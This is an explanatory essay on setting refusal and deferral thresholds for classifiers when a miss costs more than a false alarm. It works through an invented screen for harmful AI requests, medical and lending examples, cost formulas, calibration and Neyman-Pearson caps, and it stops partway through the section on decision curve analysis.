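# Setting deferral and refusal thresholds in AI systems when a missed case costs more than a false alarm

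## The two errors and the three possible responses

A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, gives each case a score. The higher the score, the more likely the case is one the system is meant to stop, such as a spam email, a cloudy pixel in a satellite image, or a request for help with a weapon. The system lets a case through if its score is below a cut-off called the decision threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the system either refuses the case or hands it to someone else.

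Such a system can let through a case it should have stopped (a miss, or false negative) or stop a harmless one (a false alarm, or false positive). The two errors seldom do equal harm. A missed tumour can kill, while a false alarm usually brings worry and another scan. When a miss does much more harm, it makes sense to accept many false alarms to avoid one miss, but it is hard to say how many.

People worked on this problem long before AI. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) traces the standard tools to signal detection theory, which engineers developed for electronic signals in the 1950s and psychology and medicine later adopted. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of classifiers that may decline to decide, traces them back at least to papers by Chow and by Hellman in 1970.

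### One screen and 10,000 requests

Take an invented example. A company runs an AI model and screens requests before the model answers them. Out of 10,000 requests, 100 are harmful. At its current threshold the screen sorts them like this:

| | Stopped | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 84 | 16 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,583 | 8,317 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,667 | 8,333 | 10,000 |

A positive case is one that the system ought to stop, so the positives here are the 100 harmful requests. Their share of everything that comes in, 1%, is the prevalence. The 16 harmful requests in the "passed" column are the misses and the 1,583 harmless ones in the "stopped" column are the false alarms. Five measures follow from the counts:

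| Measure | Counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate: share of harmful requests that the screen passes | 16 of 100 | 16% |
| False-alarm rate: share of harmless requests that it stops | 1,583 of 9,900 | 16% |
| Share of stopped requests that are harmful | 84 of 1,667 | 5% |
| Coverage: share of all requests that it passes | 8,333 of 10,000 | 83.3% |
| Contamination: share of passed requests that are harmful | 16 of 8,333 | 0.19% |

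The screen catches 84% of the harmful requests, but 19 out of every 20 requests it stops are harmless. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so even a modest error rate on the harmless ones produces many false alarms. A manager can easily mistake the 84% for the share of stopped requests that are harmful, which is 5%, and conclude that most people the screen stops intend harm.

The first two rates describe how the screen treats each kind of request, so they can stay the same when the mix of requests changes, but the other three measures change with the mix. Suppose harmful requests rise from 1% to 10% of the total while the screen is unchanged and both error rates remain at 16%. The screen now stops 840 harmful requests and about 1,440 harmless ones, so 37% of the stopped requests are harmful. Of the roughly 7,720 requests it passes, 160 are harmful, so contamination is about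 2.1%, more than ten times the old figure.

Accuracy, the share of cases that the system gets right, is a poor guide here. The screen gets 8,401 of 10,000 requests right, or 84%. With no screen, the company would be right 99% of the time, because 99% of requests are harmless. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the similar example of a subtropical city where snow falls on 25 days in a century. A model that predicts "no snow" every day is 99.93% accurate there but has no predictive power. Accuracy also counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which is the assumption in doubt.

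Coverage and contamination matter most to whoever has to live with what comes out of the screen. Machine-learning researchers use nearly the same pair under the heading of selective prediction. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) defines coverage as the probability that the system accepts a case, and risk as the average loss over the cases it accepts. Charge a loss of 1 for each harmful request that goes through and 0 for each harmless one, and that risk is the contamination. In symbols, with s = 1 when the system passes a case and Y = 1 when the case is positive:

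coverage = P(s = 1)

contamination = P(Y = 1 | s = 1)

The designer can then minimize contamination at a coverage the business can accept, or maximize coverage while keeping contamination under some limit. With no screen, coverage is 100% and contamination equals the prevalence, 1%. The example screen cuts contamination to 0.19%, about a fifth of that, and reduces coverage by a sixth. Contamination is this low in large part because harmful requests are rare, and the screen still lets one in six of them through.

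### Where the errors come from

Both kinds of error occur because the two kinds of case can produce the same evidence. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with pressure in the eye, which tends to be high in glaucoma. In their simplified example, normal eyes give readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. With the threshold at 30, the doctor misses diseased eyes that read below 30 and raises a false alarm over normal eyes that read above it. Lowering the threshold catches more diseased eyes but also raises more false alarms. Only evidence with less overlap can reduce both errors together.

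In their mammography illustration, a radiologist who acts whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 0.05 finds 80% of cancers and raises a false alarm for 20% of the women without cancer. If the radiologist acts at 0.02 instead, the figures become 95% and 50%. The lower threshold therefore finds 15 more cancers per 100 women who have cancer and raises 30 more false alarms per 100 women who do not. The number of extra false alarms for each extra cancer found depends on how common cancer is. If 500 women in 10,000 had cancer, the lower threshold would find 75 more cancers and cause 2,850 more false alarms. That is 38 false alarms for each extra cancer found, and the quality of the mammogram does not determine whether that is too many.

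Google notes in its glossary that a human chooses the threshold and that training does not supply it. A patient with a score of 0.95 counts as ill under a threshold of 0.94 and as healthy under one of 0.97. Often people leave the threshold at the software's default, which is 0.5 in *scikit-learn*, a widely used programming library. *Cost-Sensitive Learning*, an online textbook chapter, gives two reasons why that default may be wrong: the scores may be systematically too high or too low, and one error may matter more than the other.

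The first of those reasons depends on the difference between a score and a calibrated probability. A score only has to put cases in a useful order, while a calibrated probability also has to match observed frequency, so that one in ten of all the cases scored 0.1 is positive. Suppose the example screen had given a score of 0.9 to each of the 1,667 requests it stopped. If that score were a calibrated probability, about 1,500 of those requests would be harmful, but only 84 are. The score would be far too high as a probability but still useful, because a harmful request is about five times as likely as a harmless one to be stopped. Anyone who wants to set a threshold from error costs needs to know whether their scores are calibrated.

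Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting only how well the scores order the cases. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. AUROC is useful for comparing classifiers, but a system in use has to run at a particular threshold. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) make this point in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* about detectors that flag images unlike those in a model's training data. They set one such detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of familiar images. It then missed 4.3% of the images from one unfamiliar collection, 11.4% from another and 50.9% from a third, which consisted of photographs of house numbers. A miss rate therefore applies only to the kind of positive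 case used to measure it, so the 16% in the example could not be assumed to hold for a new style of harmful request.

### Passing, deferring and refusing

A request in the "stopped" column of the table of requests may be either deferred or refused, so the system has three possible responses in all. It can pass a request, which lets it go ahead; defer it to a human or another system, which then decides; or refuse it without involving another decision-maker.

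A false alarm has different consequences under refusal and deferral. If the company refuses all 1,667 stopped requests, 1,583 people with harmless requests get no answer, which is called over-refusal. If it defers the requests to a reviewer who never errs, those 1,583 people get their answer after a delay, the reviewer blocks the 84 harmful requests, and the company pays for 1,667 reviews. Real reviewers make mistakes, and some of the 84 then get through. Coverage is 83.3% whether the company refuses or defers. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, objects to reporting deferral rates alone because they don't show what happens to the deferred cases.

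Research areas also differ in what takes over when the system abstains. According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), work on "learning to defer" usually falls back on a human expert and models that expert's performance explicitly. Ranking and recommendation systems more often fall back on a default list or take no automated action. The phrase "learning to defer" comes from *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017). In that paper, PASS means that the model defers the decision, not that it lets the case through. One of the paper's designs places two thresholds on a single score and defers the cases that fall between them.

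Writers also use the term "abstention" loosely. In the narrow sense, a model abstains when it withholds an answer because the answer may be wrong. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses the word in roughly this way, for holding back a definitive answer when the model cannot reliably resolve the query. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), uses it for any refusal to answer, whether the model says "I don't know" or turns down a dangerous request. Its framework considers whether the query has an answer, how confident the model is, and whether the query and the response fit with human values. A complete failure on any one of these is enough for the system to withhold its answer entirely.

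Refusal and abstention are better kept separate when setting thresholds, although the broad usage is reasonable for a survey because both look from the outside like a model that won't answer. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may be able to answer correctly, and a correct answer is what would make the response dangerous. When a model abstains on an obscure date in local history, the worst outcome it is guarding against is that the user believes something false. The positive case in refusal is a harmful request, and in abstention it is an answer that would be wrong. The two decisions therefore need different probabilities, and the harm from a miss falls on different people. Wen and colleagues themselves observe that a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether a request is acceptable.

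A model can refuse too much or too little. It can also withhold answers it would have got right or give answers it should have withheld. A system that always stops or never stops can score well on a test that measures only one error from either pair. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents hold back from acting when they should, measures both errors together.

### "Positive" is only a label

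Calling harmful requests the positives is a convention. The company could instead describe the same screen as a detector of legitimate customers. Harmless requests would then be the positives, the 1,583 stopped customers would be false negatives, and the 16 harmful requests that got through would be false positives. The false-positive rate happens to be 16% under both descriptions, but it refers to stopped customers in the first and to harmful requests that got through in the second. Someone who has heard that false positives do little harm will therefore act sensibly under the first description but recklessly under the second.

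This confusion appears in published work. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that some papers on detecting unfamiliar images treat familiar images as positive, some treat unfamiliar ones as positive, and some never specify. A popular measure in that field is the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%. If unfamiliar images are positive, this is a false-alarm rate, the share of familiar images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. If familiar images are positive, it is a miss rate, the share of unfamiliar images accepted when the detector accepts 95% of the familiar ones. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) adds that studies cite one another and switch between the two without explanation. The inconsistency has continued since then. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*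 (2026) states that it counts familiar images as positive, so its "false positive" is an unfamiliar image that the detector accepted.

A claim about costs therefore has to describe the errors themselves. "Letting one harmful request through is as bad as refusing 100 harmless ones" is clear however the errors are labelled. It also sets the cost ratio (the cost of one miss divided by the cost of one false alarm) at 100.

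Whether a screen is worth having can depend on how much a miss costs relative to a false alarm. If each false alarm costs 1 and the company refuses whatever the screen stops, then at a cost ratio of 10, the 16 misses cost 160 and the 1,583 false alarms cost 1,583, for a total of 1,743. Without the screen, there would be 100 misses, costing 1,000, so the company would be better off switching it off. At a ratio of 100, the screen's errors cost 3,183, while having no screen costs 10,000. Even then, the current threshold may not be the best one. A lower threshold would catch some of the 16 harmful requests the screen misses, but it would also stop more of the 8,317 harmless ones that now go through.

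## Deriving the threshold from the costs

The best threshold for the example screen depends on what its errors cost and how likely each request is to be harmful. For now, we assume the costs are known. C_FN is the cost of a miss, C_FP is the cost of a false alarm, and p is the calibrated probability that a case is positive.

If the system passes the case, it errs only when the case is positive, so passing costs p × C_FN on average. If it stops the case, it errs only when the case is harmless, so stopping costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average. Stopping is cheaper when

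(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), so the system should stop the case when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Dividing the top and bottom by C_FP turns the right-hand side into 1 / (1 + r), where r is the cost ratio. The units therefore don't matter. In the lending example in *Cost-Sensitive Learning*, a loan to a defaulter costs 1,000 and turning away a reliable borrower costs 10. The threshold is 10/1,010, the same as for costs of 100 and 1.

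| Cost ratio | Stop the case when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| 5 | 1/6 = 0.167 |
| 20 | 1/21 = 0.048 |
| 100 | 1/101 = 0.0099 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,001 = 0.0010 |

When a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold for refusal is only 1/101. Among 101 requests that each have that probability of being harmful, one is harmful on average. Refusing them all causes 100 false alarms and passing them all causes one miss, so the two choices are equally bad. The default threshold of 0.5 is right only when the two errors cost the same. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), the standard reference for this rule, gives the example of a bank that rationally declines a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

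The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the cost ratio that a threshold of p implies, which is (1 − p)/p. The radiologist in the earlier mammography example, who acts when the probability of cancer exceeds 0.05, behaves as if a missed cancer were 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A threshold of 0.02 implies a ratio of 49.

### When correct decisions also have costs

The two-cost formula assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. Elkan's general version gives each combination of decision and truth its own cost:

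| | Case is harmless | Case is positive |
|---|---|---|
| System passes it | C_00 | C_01 (miss) |
| System stops it | C_10 (false alarm) | C_11 |

The threshold becomes

p* = (C_10 − C_00) / (C_10 − C_00 + C_01 − C_11)

Here C_10 − C_00 is the extra cost of stopping a harmless case instead of passing it, and C_01 − C_11 is the saving from stopping a harmful one. Suppose a miss costs 100 and a false alarm costs 1, but some people find help elsewhere after the company refuses their harmful requests, so a correct refusal still leaves an average harm of 20. Refusing a harmful request then saves 80 instead of 100, and the threshold rises from 1/101 to 1/81.

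Elkan's "reasonableness" conditions require both differences to be positive. If stopping a harmless case costs no more than passing it, while stopping a positive one still saves something, the best policy is to stop every case regardless of its score. If stopping a positive case saves nothing, perhaps because everyone refused gets the same help elsewhere, the best policy is to pass every case, again regardless of score.

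Elkan also requires every entry to use the same baseline, and uses a well-known German loan dataset to show how easily people break this rule. The costs supplied with the data are 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. But refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the two entries for refusal should be equal. Elkan compares two groups of four customers. The bank ends up 4 down on a group with one customer for each combination of decision and outcome, and 4 ahead on a group of four borrowers who all repay. The true difference is 8, but the published costs make it 6.

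This mistake distorts the totals but happens not to change the threshold, which is 1/6 either way. Ling and Sheng (2008) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* that adding a constant to one column of the table changes no decision, and the published loan costs differ from the coherent ones by exactly such a constant. Double counting does more damage. If the bank enters the lost profit of 1 both as a cost of refusing a good customer and as a gain from approving one, the threshold rises to 2/7, and the bank makes loans on which it should expect to lose money.

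### From probabilities to scores

Many classifiers produce a score x that is not a probability. The cost rule still applies if the designer knows how often each kind of case gets each score. Let f1(x) be the density of positive cases at score x, f0(x) the density of harmless ones, and π the prevalence. Bayes' theorem then gives the odds that a case with score x is positive:

p / (1 − p) = [π / (1 − π)] × [f1(x) / f0(x)]

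The last factor, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more typical the score is of positive cases than of harmless ones. In terms of odds, the cost rule is to stop when p/(1 − p) exceeds C_FP/C_FN. Combining the two gives

f1(x) / f0(x) > (C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − π) / π

This version includes prevalence, which the earlier one left out because a calibrated p already accounts for it. Using this version's cut-off with p would therefore count prevalence twice. With a prevalence of 1% and a cost ratio of 100, the right-hand side is 99/100, or 0.99, which is the correct cut-off for a likelihood ratio. If someone applies it to the odds p/(1 − p) instead, the system will stop a case only when p exceeds 0.497, which is almost the default threshold of 0.5 that the cost-based threshold was supposed to replace.

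The prevalence also has to be the rate among the cases the system will handle in use. De Paula, Mouriño and Domingues (2026) derive the same condition for medical tests in *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection*, and they warn against taking the prevalence from the study sample. If a laboratory recruits 500 patients and 500 healthy volunteers, the sample prevalence is 50% however rare the disease is.

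### The example screen, worked through

The counts in the opening table come from a model in which scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, with mean 0 for harmless requests, mean 2 for harmful ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The likelihood ratio at score x is then e^(2x − 2). Setting it equal to 0.99 gives x = 1 + ln(0.99)/2, or about 0.995. A request with that score has a 1/101 probability of being harmful.

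At that threshold the screen misses 15.7% of harmful requests and stops 16.0% of harmless ones. The expected cost per request is 0.01 × 0.157 × 100 for the misses plus 0.99 × 0.160 × 1 for the false alarms, which comes to 0.316. (The total of 3,183 for 10,000 requests in the previous section is slightly higher because it rounds the misses up to 16.) If a false alarm costs 1, the alternatives compare as follows:

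| Policy | Misses per 100 harmful requests | False alarms per 9,900 harmless requests | Expected cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop nothing | 100 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Stop when p exceeds 0.5 (score 3.30) | 90 | 5 | 0.903 |
| Stop when p exceeds 1/101 (score 0.995) | 16 | 1,583 | 0.316 |
| Stop everything | 0 | 9,900 | 0.990 |

So the example screen was already at its best threshold for a cost ratio of 100. With the default threshold of 0.5, it would be right about 99% of the time but save the company less than a tenth of what it would cost to have no screen.

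The best score threshold changes substantially with the cost ratio. At a ratio of 20 it is 1.80, with 42 misses and 356 false alarms. At 1,000 it is −0.16, with about 2 misses and 5,565 false alarms, so the company would refuse more than half of its legitimate customers. If the true ratio is 100, setting the threshold for a ratio of 50 or 200 raises the company's expected cost by only 9%, while setting it for 10 or 1,000 raises it by about 80%.

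A change in prevalence also moves the score threshold. If harmful requests rise from 1% to 10% of the total and the cost ratio stays at 100, the probability threshold remains 1/101, but the score at which a request reaches that probability falls from 0.995 to −0.20. If a company left its score threshold at 0.995, its average cost per request would be 1.72, compared with 0.66 at the new best threshold and 0.90 if it refused every request.

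A classifier that reports probabilities has the same problem if its probabilities reflect the old mix. Elkan proves a correction formula that amounts to multiplying each request's odds of being harmful by the factor by which the prevalence odds changed. Here the prevalence odds rise from 1/99 to 1/9, a factor of 11, so a probability of 1/101 becomes about 0.10. The correction is valid only if harmful and harmless requests each still look as they did before.

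### The rule on the ROC curve

The ROC curve shows how a classifier performs at every possible threshold. Its horizontal axis is the false-alarm rate, and its vertical axis is the share of positive cases that the system catches. The curve starts in the bottom-left corner, where the threshold is so high that the system stops nothing. As the threshold falls, the curve climbs towards the top-right corner, where the system stops everything. The AUROC from the previous section is the area under this curve.

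Lowering the threshold slightly at score x catches extra positive cases in proportion to f1(x) and adds false alarms in proportion to f0(x). The slope of the curve at that point is therefore the likelihood ratio, and the best threshold lies where

slope = (C_FP × (1 − π)) / (C_FN × π)

In the example, this slope is 0.99. If the two errors cost the same, it would be 99, which is found on the steep part of the curve near the bottom-left corner, where the system stops very little. At a cost ratio of 1,000, it would be 0.099, which is found on the flat part near the top right.

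The slope also helps in choosing between classifiers. On the same graph, all points with equal expected cost lie on a straight line with this slope. Lines nearer the top left have lower expected cost, so the best classifier is the one whose curve touches the line nearest the top left. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* compares four classifiers under one set of conditions that gives a slope of 5 and another that gives 1/5. Two of the four cannot be best at any costs, because their curves always lie below the other two curves or straight lines between points on them.

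Medical researchers often use the Youden threshold, the point where the slope is 1. It maximizes the share of sick people caught plus the share of healthy people cleared. De Paula and colleagues show that it minimizes expected cost only when C_FP × (1 − π) equals C_FN × π. In the example, the two sides happen to be close, at 99 and 100. In antibody data on the virus that causes COVID-19, their cost-based threshold reduced the estimated expected cost by up to 63% compared with the Youden threshold when the costs were unequal.

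Machine-learning practitioners more often tune the threshold to maximize F1, which balances the share of positives caught against the share of stopped cases that are positive. Koyejo, Natarajan and colleagues prove in *Consistent Binary Classification with Generalized Performance Metrics* that the best rule for F1 and many similar measures is also a threshold on p. For F1, that threshold is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. The example screen can reach an F1 of about 0.32, so the threshold would be 0.16. Maximizing F1 here therefore treats a miss as only about five times as bad as a false alarm, and the screen misses 68 of the 100 harmful requests.

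A single cut-off on the score works when a higher score always means a higher likelihood ratio. De Paula and colleagues prove that the best cut-off is then unique, provided that the curve has the required slope somewhere. Two normal distributions with equal spread meet the first condition. If the harmful scores in the example had a standard deviation of 2, that condition would fail, because harmful requests would be more common than harmless ones at extremely low scores as well as high ones. Converting each score to a calibrated probability before applying the threshold avoids this problem.

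### Moving the threshold or reweighting the training data

A developer can also account for costs by leaving the threshold at 0.5 and changing the training data. Elkan proves that the developer must keep every harmful example and multiply the number of harmless ones by C_FP/C_FN. If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, a developer with 100 harmful and 9,900 harmless examples would keep 99 of the harmless ones, or keep them all and give each a weight of 1/100. This can work because, as Ling and Sheng put it, prevalence and costs are interchangeable, so doubling the share of harmful cases has the same effect as doubling the cost of a miss.

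Elkan nevertheless recommends training on the unaltered data and applying the cost formula to the resulting probabilities. He argues that changing the mix of positives and negatives has little effect on what common methods learn. A Bayesian classifier models each class separately and then combines the models with the prevalence, so a new mix changes only the prevalence term. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of questions about their features, and those questions stay much the same whatever the mix. Pruning, which later removes branches, is more sensitive. When positives are rare, a standard method often prunes the tree until it labels every case harmless. Elkan therefore recommends leaving the tree unpruned and smoothing its probability estimates.

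There is also recent evidence on neural networks, which came to dominate the field after Elkan wrote. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognize conditions in chest X-rays and objects in small photographs. They trained one version with a chosen class, such as pneumonia, weighted 99 times as heavily as the others. They trained the other without weights and adjusted its predictions afterwards. When both were scored on the weighted objective, the unweighted networks had a lower average loss in every comparison, including 7% lower for pneumonia and 27% lower for pictures of cats.

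Autor and colleagues offer an explanation for why training without weights and then adjusting the predictions worked better than training with weights. When errors on pneumonia count 99 times as much, a network can do fairly well by predicting a high probability of pneumonia for almost every X-ray, so it gains less from learning to tell the X-rays apart. The advantage was usually smaller and less consistent for final classifications than for probabilities. It was still about 6% for pneumonia, but there was none on average for two other chest conditions. The adjustment was essential, since networks trained without weights and left unadjusted did significantly worse than the weighted ones.

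Discarding data can also harm calibration. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) measured how resampling affects the probabilities from groups of decision trees. Randomly discarding examples of the common class harmed calibration much more than SMOTE, a method that adds artificial examples of the rare class, especially when the rare class was very rare. SMOTE harmed calibration only slightly, and its better separation of the classes usually made up for that. *Balancing the Scales*, a 2024 comparison summarized in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026), found that adjusting the threshold was more consistently effective than SMOTE or class weights.

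Developers should also avoid applying both corrections. If the company discards 99% of its harmless examples and then uses a threshold of 1/101 on the new model's probabilities, it counts the cost ratio twice, as if it were 10,000. The example screen would then refuse about 90% of harmless requests.

Reweighting can help when the model is too simple to represent the true probabilities. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra, 2010) shows this with a classifier that has to separate two groups with a straight line although the ideal boundary is curved. Changing the threshold shifts the line without turning it, but the best direction for the line depends on the cost ratio, and the best lines at the two extremes are at right angles. Reweighting lets the line turn so that it fits best where errors matter most. If the model can represent the true probabilities,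 Dmochowski and colleagues prove that moving the threshold is optimal given enough data, and the developer need not retrain when the costs change.

Their experiments used linear models, and the benefit of reweighting depended on the amount of data. It was small on two medical datasets with 306 and 748 cases. On a set of about 41,000 brain recordings, only 830 of them positive, reweighting came close to the best method they tried. On 1,000 loan applications to a German bank, reweighting raised the average value per applicant from 3.0 to 19.8 Deutsche Marks. A paired test favoured reweighting, but the standard errors of these averages were 18.1 and 14.7, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

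For a flexible model, the evidence favours training on the data as they are and moving the threshold. With a simple model and plenty of positive examples, both approaches are worth trying, and the fair comparison is expected cost on data that neither version has used.

### When some misses are much worse than others

So far every miss has had the same cost. In Elkan's card-payment example the cost depends on the size x of the payment in dollars. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the bank x, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2% of x. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Putting these values into the general formula gives

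p* = (20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x)

The bank should therefore refuse a $10 payment only if the probability of fraud exceeds 40%. For a $100 payment the threshold is 15%, for $1,000 it is 3.8%, and for $10,000 it is 2.1%.

The same reasoning applies to requests to an AI model. If passing a particular request would do harm H when the request is harmful, the system should compare expected harm with the expected cost of stopping, and refuse when

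p × H > (1 − p) × C_FP

Suppose a false alarm costs 1. One request has a 30% chance of being harmful, but the harm would be only 2. Its expected harm is 0.6 and the expected cost of refusing it is 0.7, so the system should allow it. A second request has only a 0.2% chance of being harmful, but the harm would be 10,000. Its expected harm is 20, so the system should refuse it. No single probability threshold produces both decisions, because any threshold low enough to stop the second request also stops the first.

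When costs vary from case to case, the system has to estimate the cost of each new case as well as its probability, as Elkan noted in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare* (2001). An alternative is to train on examples that each carry their own cost. Scott's *Surrogate Losses and Regret Bounds for Cost-Sensitive Classification with Example-Dependent Costs* gives conditions under which this training minimizes the expected cost. Both approaches require someone to quantify the harm first.

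## Putting a value on each error

A bank can find the cost of a bad loan in its accounts, but a missed cancer or an answered request for weapons advice has no price, so a hospital or an AI company has to get its cost ratio some other way. *Bridging Cost-sensitive and Neyman-Pearson Paradigms for Asymmetric Binary Classification* (Li, Tong and Li, 2020) reports that experts have supplied costs in a few areas, such as consumer credit and heart disease. It also reports that in most applications, users choose the costs arbitrarily or tune them until some measure of accuracy looks good.

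### What goes into each cost

How serious a miss is depends on how severe the harm is, whether anyone can undo it, and whether a later check will catch the miss. A bank can often reverse a payment, but nobody can take back instructions that a reader has already copied. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) gives the example of a urologist who reasons that doctors can still catch most prostate cancers at a curable stage if they put off a biopsy. Missing a cancer at that point is therefore less serious than the word "cancer" suggests.

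The threshold also depends on how much good stopping does. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a hypothetical drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and gives 1% of the people who take it an equally bad side effect. The drug does more good than harm only for patients whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

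The harm from a false alarm depends on what the wrongly stopped person does next. Someone whose harmless request a model refuses may reword it and lose a minute, give up, or turn to a less careful system. False alarms can also make the system less effective. In *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?*, Marwah, Narayanan and colleagues describe alarm fatigue, in which security staff see so many false alarms that they start to ignore all alarms. They also say that a missed ransomware attack may do several orders of magnitude more harm than a false alarm, while for a detector of port scans (probes for open network connections) the two errors may be about equally harmful.

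In an invented example, one in ten of the harmful requests that get past a screen leads to a $5,000 fraud, and a payment provider blocks half of those frauds. A miss then costs 0.1 × 0.5 × $5,000, or $250. Of the people the screen wrongly refuses, 80% reword their request at a cost of $0.50 and 20% give up something worth $10, so a false alarm costs $2.40 on average. The ratio of a miss's cost to a false alarm's is about 104. If the provider blocked nine in ten of the frauds, the ratio would fall to about 21.

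The ratio also depends on whose losses count. Fraud victims bear most of the $250 cost of a miss, and refused users bear most of the $2.40 cost of a false alarm. If the company counted only its own losses, it might set the ratio too low because the victims are not its customers, or too high because one miss could attract more press coverage than many needless refusals.

### Asking for the ratio directly

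When nobody can itemize the harm, it is often enough to ask how many needless stops you would accept to prevent one miss. If the answer is r, the threshold is 1/(1 + r), so an answer of 9 means stopping a case when the probability that it needs stopping is at least 10%.

Vickers and his co-authors ask doctors for the largest number of biopsies they would do to find one dangerous cancer. An answer of 10 means nine needless biopsies for each cancer found, which again gives a threshold of 10%. They also ask for a range, because people find it easier to rule out extremes. Their urologist would not biopsy anyone with a risk below 5%, which is roughly the rate of high-grade cancer among all 70-year-olds and close to the 4% risk of infection from the biopsy. He also cannot imagine many patients refusing a biopsy at a risk above 20%. His range therefore runs from 19 needless biopsies per cancer found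 down to 4.

*A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* asks a doctor to rate how much regret each error would cause, from 0 to 100. If a doctor rated failing to give a necessary treatment at 70 and giving an unnecessary one at 10, the ratio would be 7 and the threshold 1/8. The scale works poorly for extreme cases, since whole-number answers above zero cannot give a ratio above 100.

One can also ask for the threshold and calculate the cost ratio from it. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) offers both methods for deciding whether to approve a factory's production process. A manager can state either a cost ratio or the highest tolerable probability that the process is inadequate.

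People answer such questions more carefully when they can see the consequences. Someone who sets the ratio at 1,000 should be told that the example screen would then refuse more than half of harmless requests. If that seems absurd, they should lower the ratio or ask for a better screen.

### Capping the miss rate

Li and colleagues call it ethically impossible to put a value on a missed cancer, and *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) similarly says that harms such as anxiety and pain are hard to value precisely. The Neyman-Pearson approach doesn't require these values. The designer sets the highest acceptable miss rate, then minimizes false alarms without exceeding it. If the system flags cases that score above a single threshold, the designer uses the highest threshold that keeps the miss rate within the limit.

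A cap nevertheless implies a price. In the normal-scores example, a 1% cap on misses puts the threshold at a score of −0.33. The likelihood ratio there is 0.0705 and harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so a slightly lower threshold would add 99/0.0705, or about 1,400, false alarms for each extra harmful request it caught. A company that stops at this point acts as if one miss were as bad as 1,400 false alarms. Other caps imply other prices:

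| Cap on the miss rate | Score threshold | Harmless requests stopped | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.16 | 12% | 72 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 24% | 170 |
| 5% | 0.36 | 36% | 360 |
| 1% | −0.33 | 63% | 1,400 |
| 0.1% | −1.09 | 86% | 6,500 |

Li and colleagues note that the two approaches select the same ideal classifier when the designer knows the true error rates. They also describe users who try one cost ratio after another until the measured miss rate falls below a target. Those users have a cap in mind, and the "costs" are only a dial for reaching it. (A cap that holds on test data may still fail on new cases, which is a separate problem of limited data.)

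A cap is practical because a regulator can write it into a rule and an auditor can check compliance using a set of known harmful requests. It also doesn't require an estimate of prevalence, which a company may not have.

Its main weakness is that it places no limit on false alarms. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) uses COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending by criminal defendants, to show how large the uncapped error can become. The implied ratio also changes with prevalence, even when the cap stays at 1%. It would be about 130 if 10% of requests were harmful instead of 1%.

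This makes a uniform cap on the miss rate wasteful. Suppose a company has two services that each receive 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful in the first and 1,000 in the second. If it uses the example screen and caps the miss rate at 1% in both, it misses 11 harmful requests and raises about 11,870 false alarms. With a cost ratio of about 510 in both services instead, it would raise the same number of false alarms and miss about 5 harmful requests. The gain comes from loosening the screen where catching one more harmful request adds 1,400 false alarms and tightening it where catching one more adds 130. The company would then miss 3.4% of harmful requests in the first service and 0.1% in the second. Some people would consider this unfair to those harmed by the first service's misses.

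A cap also has to specify what it limits. If "no more than 1%" limits contamination, the example company would meet it with no screen at all. If it limits each passed request's chance of being harmful, the company would have to stop about 16% of harmless requests. If it limits the miss rate, the company would have to stop 63% of harmless requests.

The two approaches work best together. A company that finds it easier to agree on a cap on the miss rate can calculate the value this implies for a missed case and ask whether anyone would defend it. A company that starts with a value can check whether it could publicly admit to the resulting miss rate.

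### Comparing systems when the ratio is in dispute

People who disagree about the ratio may still agree on which system to use. Vickers and Elkin introduced a way to find out in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). It calculates a system's net benefit at each threshold probability p_t:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p_t/(1 − p_t)

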